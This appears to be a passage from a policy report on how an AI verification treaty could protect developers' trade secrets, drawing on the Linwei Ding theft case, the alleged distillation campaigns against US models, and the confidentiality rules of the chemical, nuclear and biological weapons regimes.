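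The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets remain. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Other insiders have received far longer sentences. Peter Williams, a senior manager at an American defence contractor, got 87 months for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. An engineer who expected a sentence like Ding's might think stealing a leading developer's methods was worth the risk.

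In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. It said the investor MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). So far, the courts have established that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did so for the Chinese state.

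A narrow declaration would not have included the files Ding took, because a treaty partner can count Google's chips without learning how they communicate. But an inspector who wanted to repeat part of a training run might need some of the same software, and would then have access to secrets much like those in the files.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a common and often legitimate technique, but American companies forbid competitors from using their models this way.

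The strongest official accusation comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is an intelligence assessment, not a court finding, and saying the government was aware of the extraction is a much weaker claim than saying it directed it. Some of the detail also looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. China called the American claims "unfounded accusations", according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

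Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its head of threat intelligence called the resulting gains "meaningful" but said the company could not measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compiles these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and warns that nobody has independently verified them.

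SCSP also warns that Chinese models' progress does not prove that copying caused it. On a chart based on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the period of narrowing came before late 2024, the earliest date the three agencies give for the campaigns. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, but Chinese engineers' own work probably explains much of the change.

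### Does a declaration add much risk?

If capable states can already steal or reproduce these secrets, a narrow declaration might add little risk. The opposing argument is that a thief inside Google gets only Google's files, while a declaration system would collect verified data from every large developer in one place.

A simple formula helps to compare the two positions. Let q be the chance that a rival gets a secret without the treaty, and p the chance that the secret leaks to it through the declaration. If the two are independent, the declaration raises the rival's overall chance by

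(1 − q) × p

Suppose p is 10%. If the rival already has an 80% chance of getting the secret, the declaration adds only 2 percentage points. If the rival has a 10% chance, the declaration adds 9. The first argument is therefore strong only for secrets that are already easy to get.

The two chances are not really independent. A state that can break into Google can probably break into a government office too, and would often find secrets there that it already had, so the formula overstates the added risk from such a state. But a treaty with many members would also send data to states that could not have stolen it themselves. If a recipient government wants to help its own companies, p could be far above 10%, because the government already has the data.

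Putting the data in one place also means a single breach can reveal more. Suppose five companies each keep an inspection file on their own premises, and each file has an independent 10% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in 100,000, compared with one in ten if a single office holds them all and has a 10% chance of a breach that exposes everything. On average, half a file is stolen per year in both cases, but a complete set is worth more because a competitor could compare five training methods and adopt the best one. It would also know that inspectors had checked the files.

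The first argument is mostly right for chip totals, because outsiders can already estimate them roughly and the exact numbers soon go out of date. A verified list of every site and tenant is more sensitive, so the parties could restrict it to a few officials.

The second argument applies more strongly to training methods. Ding's conviction shows that a determined insider can steal valuable technology, but he took it from one company, and the newest files were months old when he left. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. A declaration that described every leading developer's current methods would therefore give a rival much that it probably could not get elsewhere. If a check requires seeing these methods, inspectors should read them at the company and leave without a copy.

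Weights would be the most damaging secret to lose. Neither Ding's theft nor the alleged distillation campaigns gave anyone the weights of a leading closed model. Distillation makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable, because competitors can use it to imitate part of what a released model does. But a thief with the weights could run the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it after the developer had closed every fraudulent account. The thief could also run a stolen model that had never been released, which outsiders could not have distilled. Declarations need not create this risk, because they can identify a set of weights without containing them.

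## How do chemical weapons declarations protect company data?

Governments have declared facts about private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in April 1997. The Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the substances used to make them are also used in inks, pesticides and plastics. Its 193 member states therefore declare civilian plants as well as weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of those plants. Chemical companies, like AI developers, have to reveal part of their business because of an agreement they did not sign.

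### From the plant to The Hague

Suppose a plant in Ohio mixes thiodiglycol, a solvent, into ink. Thiodiglycol can also be converted into mustard gas in one step, so the Convention lists it in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with limited civilian uses. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and similar substances, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) explains what the United States has to declare about such a plant. The declaration threshold for thiodiglycol is one tonne a year. If the plant used 61.2 tonnes of a 65% solution, the declaration would count only the 39.78 tonnes of thiodiglycol in it, rounded to three significant figures as 39.8 tonnes. Rounding this way changes a number by at most 0.5%, so it hides almost nothing from a competitor.

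States must declare a plant's past activities within 90 days of the end of the year, and its plans for the coming year at least 60 days before that year starts. If the plant later adds a declarable activity, the state must report it at least five days in advance. An AI treaty would need advance notice even more, because if states only reported past activities each year, a training run that began in January could go undeclared for almost 15 months.

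In the United States, a company's data passes through two departments. A 1999 executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, made the State Department the national authority. The order also made the Commerce Department responsible for writing the reporting rules for industry and authorized that department to obtain warrants for inspections.

The United States wrote these rules after its first declaration was due. New members have 30 days to make that declaration, and the United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997. In October 1998, Congress passed the statute that covers companies' reports. The Commerce Department published proposed rules in July 1999, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). A similar delay of more than two years under an AI treaty would last longer than most models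 stay on the market, so states should pass their statutes before they ratify.

Delivering a confidential declaration in person is deliberately slow. An accredited diplomat makes an appointment, shows an identity card at OPCW headquarters and hands over the file, and staff sign a receipt. Since July 2014, states have also been able to use a secure electronic system. The OPCW handbook asks them not to send classified files by email, post, courier or ordinary fax, because the organisation cannot guarantee that nobody read them on the way. Two staff members have to be present when a diplomat collects a confidential file about inspections or declarations.

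### What national totals reveal

Besides declaring individual sites, each state sends the OPCW aggregate national data for the previous year. These are country-wide totals of how much of each Schedule 2 chemical was produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3 chemicals, they cover only production, imports and exports. The state must break its trade down by partner country, but it does not have to identify companies or shipments. It can also withhold the exact size of small flows. If it sold 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to one country, for example, it would report "<30 tonnes".

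If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national total equals that company's output. A statistical office that applied the p-percent rule would withhold the figure, but under the Convention it goes to other governments, not to the public. For Schedule 2 chemicals, those governments learn little from the total, because the site declaration already contains the plant's quantities.

The national total weakens confidentiality more for Schedule 3 chemicals, because plants declare their output of these only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Suppose a country's only producer of phosphorus trichloride, which is used to make pesticides, makes 6,420 tonnes. Its site declaration would give only the range, but the national total would reveal the company's output to three significant figures.

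Even a second producer might not do much to hide the first one's output. Suppose the second plant declares between 200 and 1,000 tonnes, and the national total is still 6,420. A reader could subtract that range from the total and find that the larger plant makes between 5,420 and 6,220 tonnes. The midpoint, 5,820, is within 8% of the actual figure. An AI treaty that let companies declare their chips in ranges would have the same problem if it sent an exact national total to the same readers. It could give the total as a range too, or send it to a smaller group. The chemical treaty offers no model for this, because its members had not agreed on any guidelines for Schedule 3 production totals by the handbook's 2022 revision.

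The trade totals help check the declarations, since one country's export should be another country's import. The OPCW compares the two and writes to both governments when they differ. The OPCW handbook describes these mismatches as a major, long-standing issue. Some arise because some governments lack the legal powers to collect the data, or because some customs officers and traders don't know the rules. Others come from mixed-up units, or from cargoes that leave in December and arrive in January.

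An AI treaty could use the same comparison for chip exports and imports, without requiring anyone to disclose what they compute with the chips. Some mismatches would occur even when both countries report honestly. If Taiwan shipped 50,000 chips to Malaysia in late December and they arrived in January, the two countries' declarations for the year of shipment could differ by 50,000. Chips that pass through a third country would cause more confusion. In 2008, OPCW members adopted voluntary guidelines under which declarations leave out such transit and the exporter names the intended destination.

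### Who can read a declaration

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires OPCW to ask for only the minimum information it needs and to specify this as precisely as possible. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could harm that state or the treaty. The state also chooses one of three levels, which OPCW (2017) defines in its Policy on Confidentiality. Each level in the table adds to the handling rules of the one above.

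| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples | Handling within the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine correspondence, general reports on inspections | Staff mark the file and record who saw it and when |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Unpublished production methods, general cost data, inspection reports | Only staff whose duties require it have access |
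| Highly protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, samples, lists of customers and what they bought | Permission is in writing for each case, and copies normally need a second official's consent |

The state chooses which of these levels to give a declaration, based on how sensitive it considers the information. The Ohio plant would therefore have to persuade the American government that its figures deserved the highest level. If a state submits something that looks confidential but forgets to mark it, the Director-General assigns a provisional level and asks the state to confirm it. Inspectors treat unmarked sensitive information as highly protected. Even unclassified information is not automatically public. This default is much safer than the one for comments on the Commerce Department's chip rule.

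The OPCW restricts which of its employees can read confidential files. Rank alone does not give anyone access, and each job description specifies what its holder may see. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to read confidential information about activities there. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment counts as this notification, and the state can refuse a particular inspector. As far as possible, staff also store files under codes that do not directly identify the plant.

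Access outside the organisation is much wider. The Annex requires the OPCW to give member states the declarations they need to be sure of one another's compliance. OPCW policy treats every member state as having an "unquestionable need to know" this information, whatever its classification level. The level determines only how carefully readers must handle the file. An analyst in The Hague might therefore have no right to open the Ohio plant's declaration, while a foreign government could receive a copy on request. According to the text on CustomsMobile, American regulations include a warning to companies that the OPCW may pass on some confidential information in this way.

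The governments that receive a declaration must also protect it at least as well as comparable national information, and they may use it only in connection with their rights and obligations under the Convention. An official who used the Ohio plant's figures to plan a subsidy for a local ink company would therefore break the treaty, even without showing anyone the file. On request, a state must explain how it handles the information and name the people who received it. However, the state itself provides the answer, and it has little reason to disclose that a trade ministry received the information.

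A tiered AI regime would have to be stricter than the chemical system, which protects the most valuable information from other governments by leaving it out of declarations. Member states receive quantities and plans, while process diagrams and customer lists normally come up only during an inspection. If an AI declaration contained training code, even the OPCW's highest confidentiality level would not keep it from the other parties.

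### What inspectors can see and keep

A declaration shows how much thiodiglycol the Ohio plant uses, but an inspector might see how the plant makes the ink. The Annex lets the host state take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. The state can point out equipment, documents and areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Under managed access, it may shield them if it shows compliance another way.

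Inspectors may request only what their mandate requires and may not record unrelated information they come across. Photographs, plans and other documents that they need only for one plant can stay locked up there. The OPCW does not classify documents that never leave the site, but inspectors must treat them as highly protected while using them.

Inspectors can carry information out of a site by accident. The OPCW policy recognises that a laboratory could analyse traces of a company's chemicals on clothes and equipment, or even in dust. Inspectors may therefore have to clean their instruments, change their clothes or leave personal items outside. If nothing else works, they may have to leave equipment behind.

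Samples are harder to protect, because inspectors may legitimately need to take them away. A sample taken to look for a banned chemical could also contain a company's secret ingredient. Outside laboratories that analyse samples must sign secrecy agreements and afterwards destroy the samples or return them to the OPCW. These rules prevent laboratories from keeping the material, but a chemist may still remember what was in it. For AI, the equivalent might be a copy of a half-trained model, which inspectors could use to answer their question but which could also reveal much more about the developer's work.

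The host receives copies of the material that the inspectors collect. Anything not in this set is considered irrelevant to the inspection and the inspectors must return or destroy it. But the host cannot veto their findings. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant to compliance after full consultation, it stays in the preliminary findings. OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators would let the company redact what it considered confidential. Under the OPCW rule, the inspectors would make the final decision on relevance, although the state could still choose the finding's level of confidentiality.

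The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The OPCW must also make the report less sensitive, if necessary, before sending it to anyone other than the inspected state. For example, a report on the Ohio plant could confirm that its thiodiglycol went into legal products without naming the products or the customers. A report on a training run could confirm that the developer had used no forbidden data without otherwise describing the training data.

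### When a secret gets out

OPCW employees sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The Annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. Five years would be long enough for most AI secrets, since test scores and release dates lose their value much sooner. However, the Annex does not require inspectors to wait before working for a competitor. A former inspector who joined an ink company could use what they remembered without disclosing it in a way the OPCW would notice.

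If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate, even though this means the head of the OPCW is investigating its own staff. A dissatisfied state can take the matter to a separate commission. Current employees face disciplinary measures. For former employees, the policy lists a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of entitlements such as money in its provident fund. These penalties might not deter an inspector who had been offered several years' salary by a competitor. In a serious case, the Director-General can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them, but the court's country must have a law that covers the offence.

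The company is in a weak position. Under the OPCW annex, the organisation isn't liable for breaches by its staff. The Confidentiality Commission hears disputes between states or between a state and the organisation, so a company can't bring a case itself. The Director-General may consult a company's representatives during an investigation, but only if their government nominates them.

Even a government that takes up the company's case may not get a binding decision. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that the parties are free to ignore, unless the dispute is between two states that agreed in advance to accept its ruling. The commission can find a breach and recommend a remedy, but it cannot make the offending state pay the company.

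The most publicised incidents had little to do with industry. In April 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car containing Wi-Fi interception equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. The organisation was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Britain and a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria, which were more likely targets than a factory's production figures. In 2019, internal documents from the Douma investigation became public. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors, who disagreed with the organisation's account of the attack, had breached their duty of confidentiality.

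These incidents show that the organisation is a target and that insiders can leak, but they are weak evidence about company secrets. The Director-General must report to the member states every year on how the staff handled confidential information, including any losses and alleged breaches. These reports can include only leaks that someone noticed, so they would probably miss a government that quietly passed a plant's figures to a local company. Even a series of reports with no losses or breaches would not prove that the data was safe.

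### What the American statute adds

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* gives American companies several protections that the treaty does not. Its definition of confidential business information, which suggests what Congress thought companies could lose, includes chemical structures, plant designs, operating methods, the types and quantities of chemicals a plant uses, and sales. An AI statute could list architectures, training methods, data sources, compute and customers instead.

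The Act requires companies to submit reports, but the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts confidential business information in those reports from the Freedom of Information Act. The same section makes exceptions for the OPCW, other member states and committees of Congress. By naming the foreign recipients, the statute gives officials clear authority to send the data abroad.

The government can also disclose a company's information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. It must normally notify the company 30 days before disclosing the information, and the U.S. Code provides for proceedings if the company objects. This protection appears to cover only national-interest disclosures, so a company would have no similar chance to object before its declaration went to The Hague.

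If an OPCW inspector leaks a secret, the company can seek compensation from the American government. The Act treats the inspector's official actions as the United States' own, taken for a public purpose, and bars the government from claiming sovereign immunity. The company must first present evidence that an OPCW official or inspector disclosed or took its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. This is much easier for the company than proving the whole case, and the government bears the cost because it agreed to the inspections.

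The company has to give notice a year before it files a claim in the Court of Federal Claims for the taking of its property. During that year, the government must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. A chemical company whose process stays valuable for decades might tolerate this delay, but an AI developer could lose its lead before the case began.

The court must also consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. A sudden foreign copy of a little-known chemical process might suggest a leak, but the same evidence would be much weaker for AI because open models already catch up with closed ones within months. Negotiators could therefore require more direct evidence, such as records of who opened a file.

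The Act also aims to recover the money from those responsible. If the United States has to pay because of an inspector's actions, it must impose sanctions on that person for at least ten years. The same sanctions apply to any foreign company that knowingly encouraged or helped the inspector to disclose the secret. The sanctions include blocking assets, banning loans from American banks and restricting exports of controlled technology. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces sanctions for at least five years, although the president can waive these for national security reasons. The sanctions may end early if the offender compensates the United States in full.

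The U.S. Code also lets an American company sue for damages from a foreign company or individual that obtained or used its property because of wrongdoing by an inspector or an American official. Trading in stolen confidential business information can lead to a visa ban, which extends to the person's spouse and minor children.

Most of these provisions do not cover misuse by officials of another member state who received the declaration lawfully. The rules on compensation, for example, apply only to wrongdoing by inspectors, OPCW staff and American officials. If a foreign trade ministry passed the Ohio plant's figures to a local competitor, the company would struggle to claim compensation under these rules. The visa ban might still apply to the people who traded in the information, but it would not repay the company's loss. An AI statute should cover recipient governments explicitly.

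Section 102 also forbids the government from requiring a company to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the Convention, in exchange for a contract or another benefit. In *Monsanto*, the government avoided paying for some disclosures because the company had submitted data, knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell pesticides. If an AI statute copied section 102, a developer could argue that accepting a licence did not waive its right to compensation. This protection would make companies more willing to cooperate, but also make the government more cautious about what it declared.

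### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty could copy, with few changes, the rules that keep requests for information to a minimum, limit its use to the treaty's purposes, protect unmarked files by default, and keep inspection reports narrow. It would have to adapt the other rules because the AI industry has fewer companies than the chemical industry, its information becomes outdated faster, and a thief can copy its most valuable products whole.

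With so few AI companies, it is difficult to hide whose data a file contains. The Convention covers thousands of plants, so replacing a plant's name with a code gives the plant some anonymity. A code would do little to hide a data centre that used more than 1,000 megawatts, because anyone who follows the industry could guess which one it was. National totals would also expose individual AI developers more often than they expose chemical companies. An AI authority should therefore assume that readers can identify the company, and should remove sensitive details from the file itself.

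AI data goes out of date faster than chemical data, so the OPCW's default classification rule is too cautious for some of it. A chemical declaration stays classified indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets a time limit, and the OPCW needs that state's written consent to declassify it. An AI treaty could instead declassify release dates and test scores automatically after a year, unless the state objected. States would also have to submit declarations more often. Chemical plants change slowly enough for a yearly report to be useful, but a developer could train and replace a model between two yearly reports.

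The biggest change is needed because AI models are easy to copy. Someone who learned the Ohio plant's exact temperatures and ingredients would still need equipment, raw materials and skilled workers to make the ink, whereas someone who copied a model's weights could run it on rented chips the same day. The 1998 Act also sets no upper limit on the compensation the government might owe if that happened. The chemical treaty allows sensitive documents to stay at the site, but an AI treaty should require weights, training code and training data to stay there.

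The rule about equipment would need a similar change. OPCW inspectors leave their instruments behind only when cleaning and every other precaution has failed. A computer that has handled a model's weights is much harder to clean convincingly than a chemical detector, because the developer would have to trust that no hidden copy remained. AI inspectors should therefore expect to leave every device at the site. They would also need a way to test those devices before use, since a dishonest host could tamper with them between visits.

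## What happened to company data under nuclear, biological and tax agreements?

A gas centrifuge is a closer parallel to a frontier AI model than a chemical plant is, because its design is a commercial secret that can also help a government build a weapon. The machine spins uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235 from a heavier isotope. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons usually need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either if the operator connects them differently. A better design makes fuel cheaper, but a government that stole it could build a secret enrichment plant. Pakistan built its enrichment programme with designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, when he worked for a contractor on a Dutch, German and British centrifuge project.

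### Inside the centrifuge hall

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material. Some industrial countries feared that these checks, called safeguards, would raise their companies' costs and expose their methods, while American competitors went uninspected. The United States therefore offered to accept safeguards on its own civilian plants. An American government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, calls this offer critical to getting Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

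Centrifuge plants needed a more detailed agreement. Between 1980 and 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together six countries that had or were developing the technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, its European counterpart. They had to decide whether inspectors could enter the cascade halls, where thousands of connected centrifuges enrich uranium.

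Inspectors can learn a lot without going in, because all the uranium that enters a plant must either leave or still be there. If the amount inside does not change,

F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

Here F, P and W are the tonnes of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and turns it into product at 4% and waste at 0.25%. It should have about 123 tonnes of product and 877 tonnes of waste. If the operator can show only 120 tonnes of product, the missing three tonnes contain 120 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for concern about a weapon is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Inspectors can find the gap by weighing and sampling the cylinders, without seeing a centrifuge.

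But the accounts would still balance if the operator brought in uranium that it had never declared and hid the product too. It could also reconnect some machines to make weapons-grade uranium. A plant with a capacity of one million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, could in theory make enough for a bomb in about two days once the machines were connected correctly. (The IAEA's figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes roughly 5,400 units at 90% enrichment.)

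The project's solution was limited-frequency unannounced access. At plants up to that size with declared enrichment of no more than 5%, inspectors could visit the cascade halls without warning four to twelve times a year, in addition to routine inspections. The operator had to let them in within two hours. Inspectors could follow an agreed route, compare the pipes with the declared layout, look for unexpected equipment for adding or removing uranium, and measure radiation to estimate enrichment. Since the 1990s, they have also wiped surfaces to collect particles that can reveal past production of highly enriched uranium. The rotors stay inside sealed casings, and inspectors do not need to know their materials, dimensions or speed.

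The two-hour delay works because it is long enough to cover a drawing or switch off a screen, but too short to reconnect hundreds of centrifuges and remove every trace of what they made. A data centre's operator, by contrast, could stop a forbidden training run and start a permitted program within seconds. An AI treaty could therefore allow a delay to protect secrets only if tamper-resistant records showed what the chips had been doing before the inspectors arrived.

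Random visits might otherwise suit AI quite well. If a violation is visible for d days a year and inspectors make n visits on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is

1 − (1 − d ÷ 365)ⁿ

A violation visible for 30 days would overlap with at least one of four inspection visits 29% of the time, and with at least one of twelve visits 64% of the time. For a training run lasting 150 days, four visits would give an 88% chance of overlap. The inspectors would still have to recognise the run, which is much harder than noticing an extra pipe.

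Companies and governments do not always agree on what needs to be kept secret. In 2004, Brazil refused to let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors see the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende, saying that it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the two sides agreed to keep the machines largely behind panels but let inspectors examine the pipes and connections around them. The panels may have protected a valuable design, or they may have hidden one that would have embarrassed Brazil by resembling a foreign machine. The IAEA could do its work without deciding which explanation was true.

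### Managed access and the IAEA's files

After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which showed that inspecting declared plants was not enough. The IAEA and its members responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can adopt to give inspectors more information and wider access. Its declarations also cover some companies that hold no uranium. A manufacturer of centrifuge rotor tubes, for example, has to tell its government the scale of its operations, and the government passes this on to the IAEA.

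Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. Article 7 lets the host ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security requirements. An operator might cover a control panel or choose the inspectors' route through a workshop. These measures must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If inspectors can't see inside a room that could hold an enrichment cascade, the operator has to show in another way that it doesn't, perhaps by letting them take samples at the door.

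Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a strict system for protecting commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The system must include rules for handling files, conditions in staff contracts and procedures for dealing with breaches. The IAEA's board of governors must approve the system and review it periodically. Britain's version of the protocol (UK government, 2018) also says that inspections should be no more frequent or intense than their purpose requires.

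The IAEA protects company data from other governments better than the chemical weapons inspectorate does. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can read one another's declarations. The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, forbids the agency from passing what it learns to other states. The agency's board and relevant staff may see specific details only as far as their work requires. Other governments mostly receive the IAEA's conclusion about whether a country's nuclear material is accounted for.

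The agreement also lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back and read them. A state can also ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around a secret step in the process. Inspectors then measure the material that enters and leaves, without examining the step itself.

For AI, these rules suggest a confidential tier that only an international inspectorate can read. Inspectors would examine an American developer's training records, either at the inspectorate or at the company, and the Chinese government would learn only whether the training run complied. This would remove the easiest route for a leak, in which a government that receives the records shares them with its own companies. But China would have to trust the inspectorate's judgement without seeing the evidence, and the United States would have to do the same for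 Chinese developers. Rivals with only one or two important treaty partners may find that harder than the many small countries that rely on the IAEA. The two rivals could each nominate some of the inspectors, as long as those inspectors did not take the files back to their own governments.

An accounting boundary would be less useful. Inspectors could balance a data centre's chip-hours much as they balance uranium, but they could not tell from the result whether a copy of the model had left the site.

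### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text in March 2001. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks collapsed, Whitehair and Brugger reported at the time in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

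The compromise would have required less of most companies than the chemical treaty does. Under the terms described in *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), each state would have declared relevant sites by 30 April every year, including military defence programmes, the most secure laboratories, certain vaccine producers, and sites that worked with listed germs and toxins in specified ways. High-security laboratories smaller than 100 square metres would not have had to be declared solely because of their security level. Companies that used microbes to make other products for sale would in some cases have supplied general information, but they would not have received random visits unless a later conference decided otherwise.

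An international organisation could have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide, including 60 to 90 "transparency visits" to randomly selected sites. No country would have received more than seven random visits in a year, and no site more than three in five years. The host government would have decided how much the visitors saw inside. If another country suspected a site of making weapons, it could have asked for an investigation, which would have needed a majority vote of the organisation's executive council. Even then, the host would have had the final say on access, though it would have had to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying.

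One of the protocol's penalties would suit an AI treaty. A state whose yearly declaration was more than six months late would have lost access to other states' declarations. If it still did not report, it would have faced further measures.

### Washington's reasons and the industry's

Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, gave several reasons for the rejection in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of potentially relevant facilities, which changed too often for any list to stay complete. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. The protocol would therefore have sent inspectors to a small sample of an incomplete list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

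The limit of seven visits supports this argument. If the United States had 7,000 relevant facilities, random visits would have reached at most one in a thousand of them each year. It would have been hard for industry to call that a heavy burden or for supporters to call it a deterrent.

Mahley's second main concern was company secrets. He said that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit, and that the layout of ordinary equipment could show why the plant was efficient. He also said that a company would have to shield so much information that it might look suspicious, and that a competitor could make an unfounded accusation that was costly to disprove. He objected as well to provisions on American biodefence programmes, and to some countries' demands that members give up their separate export controls. One delegation had called for references to company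 secrets to be removed, arguing that they concerned only a few advanced countries.

At a press conference the same day, journalists asked whether the drug industry had decided the matter. Mahley denied this, according to the transcript in *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the industry's costs were only one part of the decision, though he thought the text protected companies' information inadequately. His denial is weak evidence on its own, because a government that had given in to lobbyists would probably have said the same.

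The industry's published position is better evidence, because the industry did not oppose every kind of inspection. Its American trade association, PhRMA, feared losing confidential information, damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulations, according to a summary from NCJRS, the US Justice Department's research library. But *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper by members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), supported the protocol. Both groups accepted annual declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and managed access. The scientists also considered visits without a suspected violation essential, but the companies considered them too risky for what they would achieve. Industry letters were similar, and Seachrist reports in the trade publication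 BioWorld that companies proposed "extensive declaration" and challenge inspections only.

The two groups also agreed on what the American law should include. A site's manager, not the government, would decide what visitors could see. The company and the government would both have to approve a declaration before it went abroad, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Companies could comment on proposed inspectors, and everyone on a visit would accept the same confidentiality terms.

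The value of the secrets explains some of this caution. According to an American law of 1999, cited in a sidebar to the article, a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and losing it could cost billions of dollars. A strain resembles model weights more closely than a chemical recipe does, because a thief who takes a few cells can grow as many more as needed. Despite having such secrets, the industry was prepared to accept investigations.

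Unlike Mahley, supporters of the protocol asked whether the Convention would be stronger with the new text than without it. Pearson and colleagues thought the text concentrated on the most relevant sites, protected the host's interests and would build confidence over time. Former ambassador James Leonard, quoted in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) alongside Mahley's testimony to Congress that July, acknowledged clear imperfections but thought that completing the protocol would improve American security. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, had backed finishing the negotiations. After the rejection, Pearson and colleagues published a reply whose subtitle called it "A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments".

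### How much did trade secrets matter?

Concerns about trade secrets probably contributed to the protocol's failure but were not the only cause. Mahley said American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, perfect protection for company data would have reduced the protocol's risk to companies without making it more useful. The companies had also accepted investigations of suspected violations, which Mahley said did not give the United States great difficulty in principle.

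Politics and neglect mattered too. An article from the Arms Control Association blamed the new Bush administration's antipathy to arms treaties. Mahley answered such criticism by saying he had made the same objections under President Clinton. In 2010, he gave another explanation, writing that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders, so agencies found faults in other countries' proposals without developing alternatives. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote this passage and conclude that the United States never seriously studied other options. Both had worked on the project that supported the protocol, but Mahley had no obvious reason to invent a criticism of his own side.

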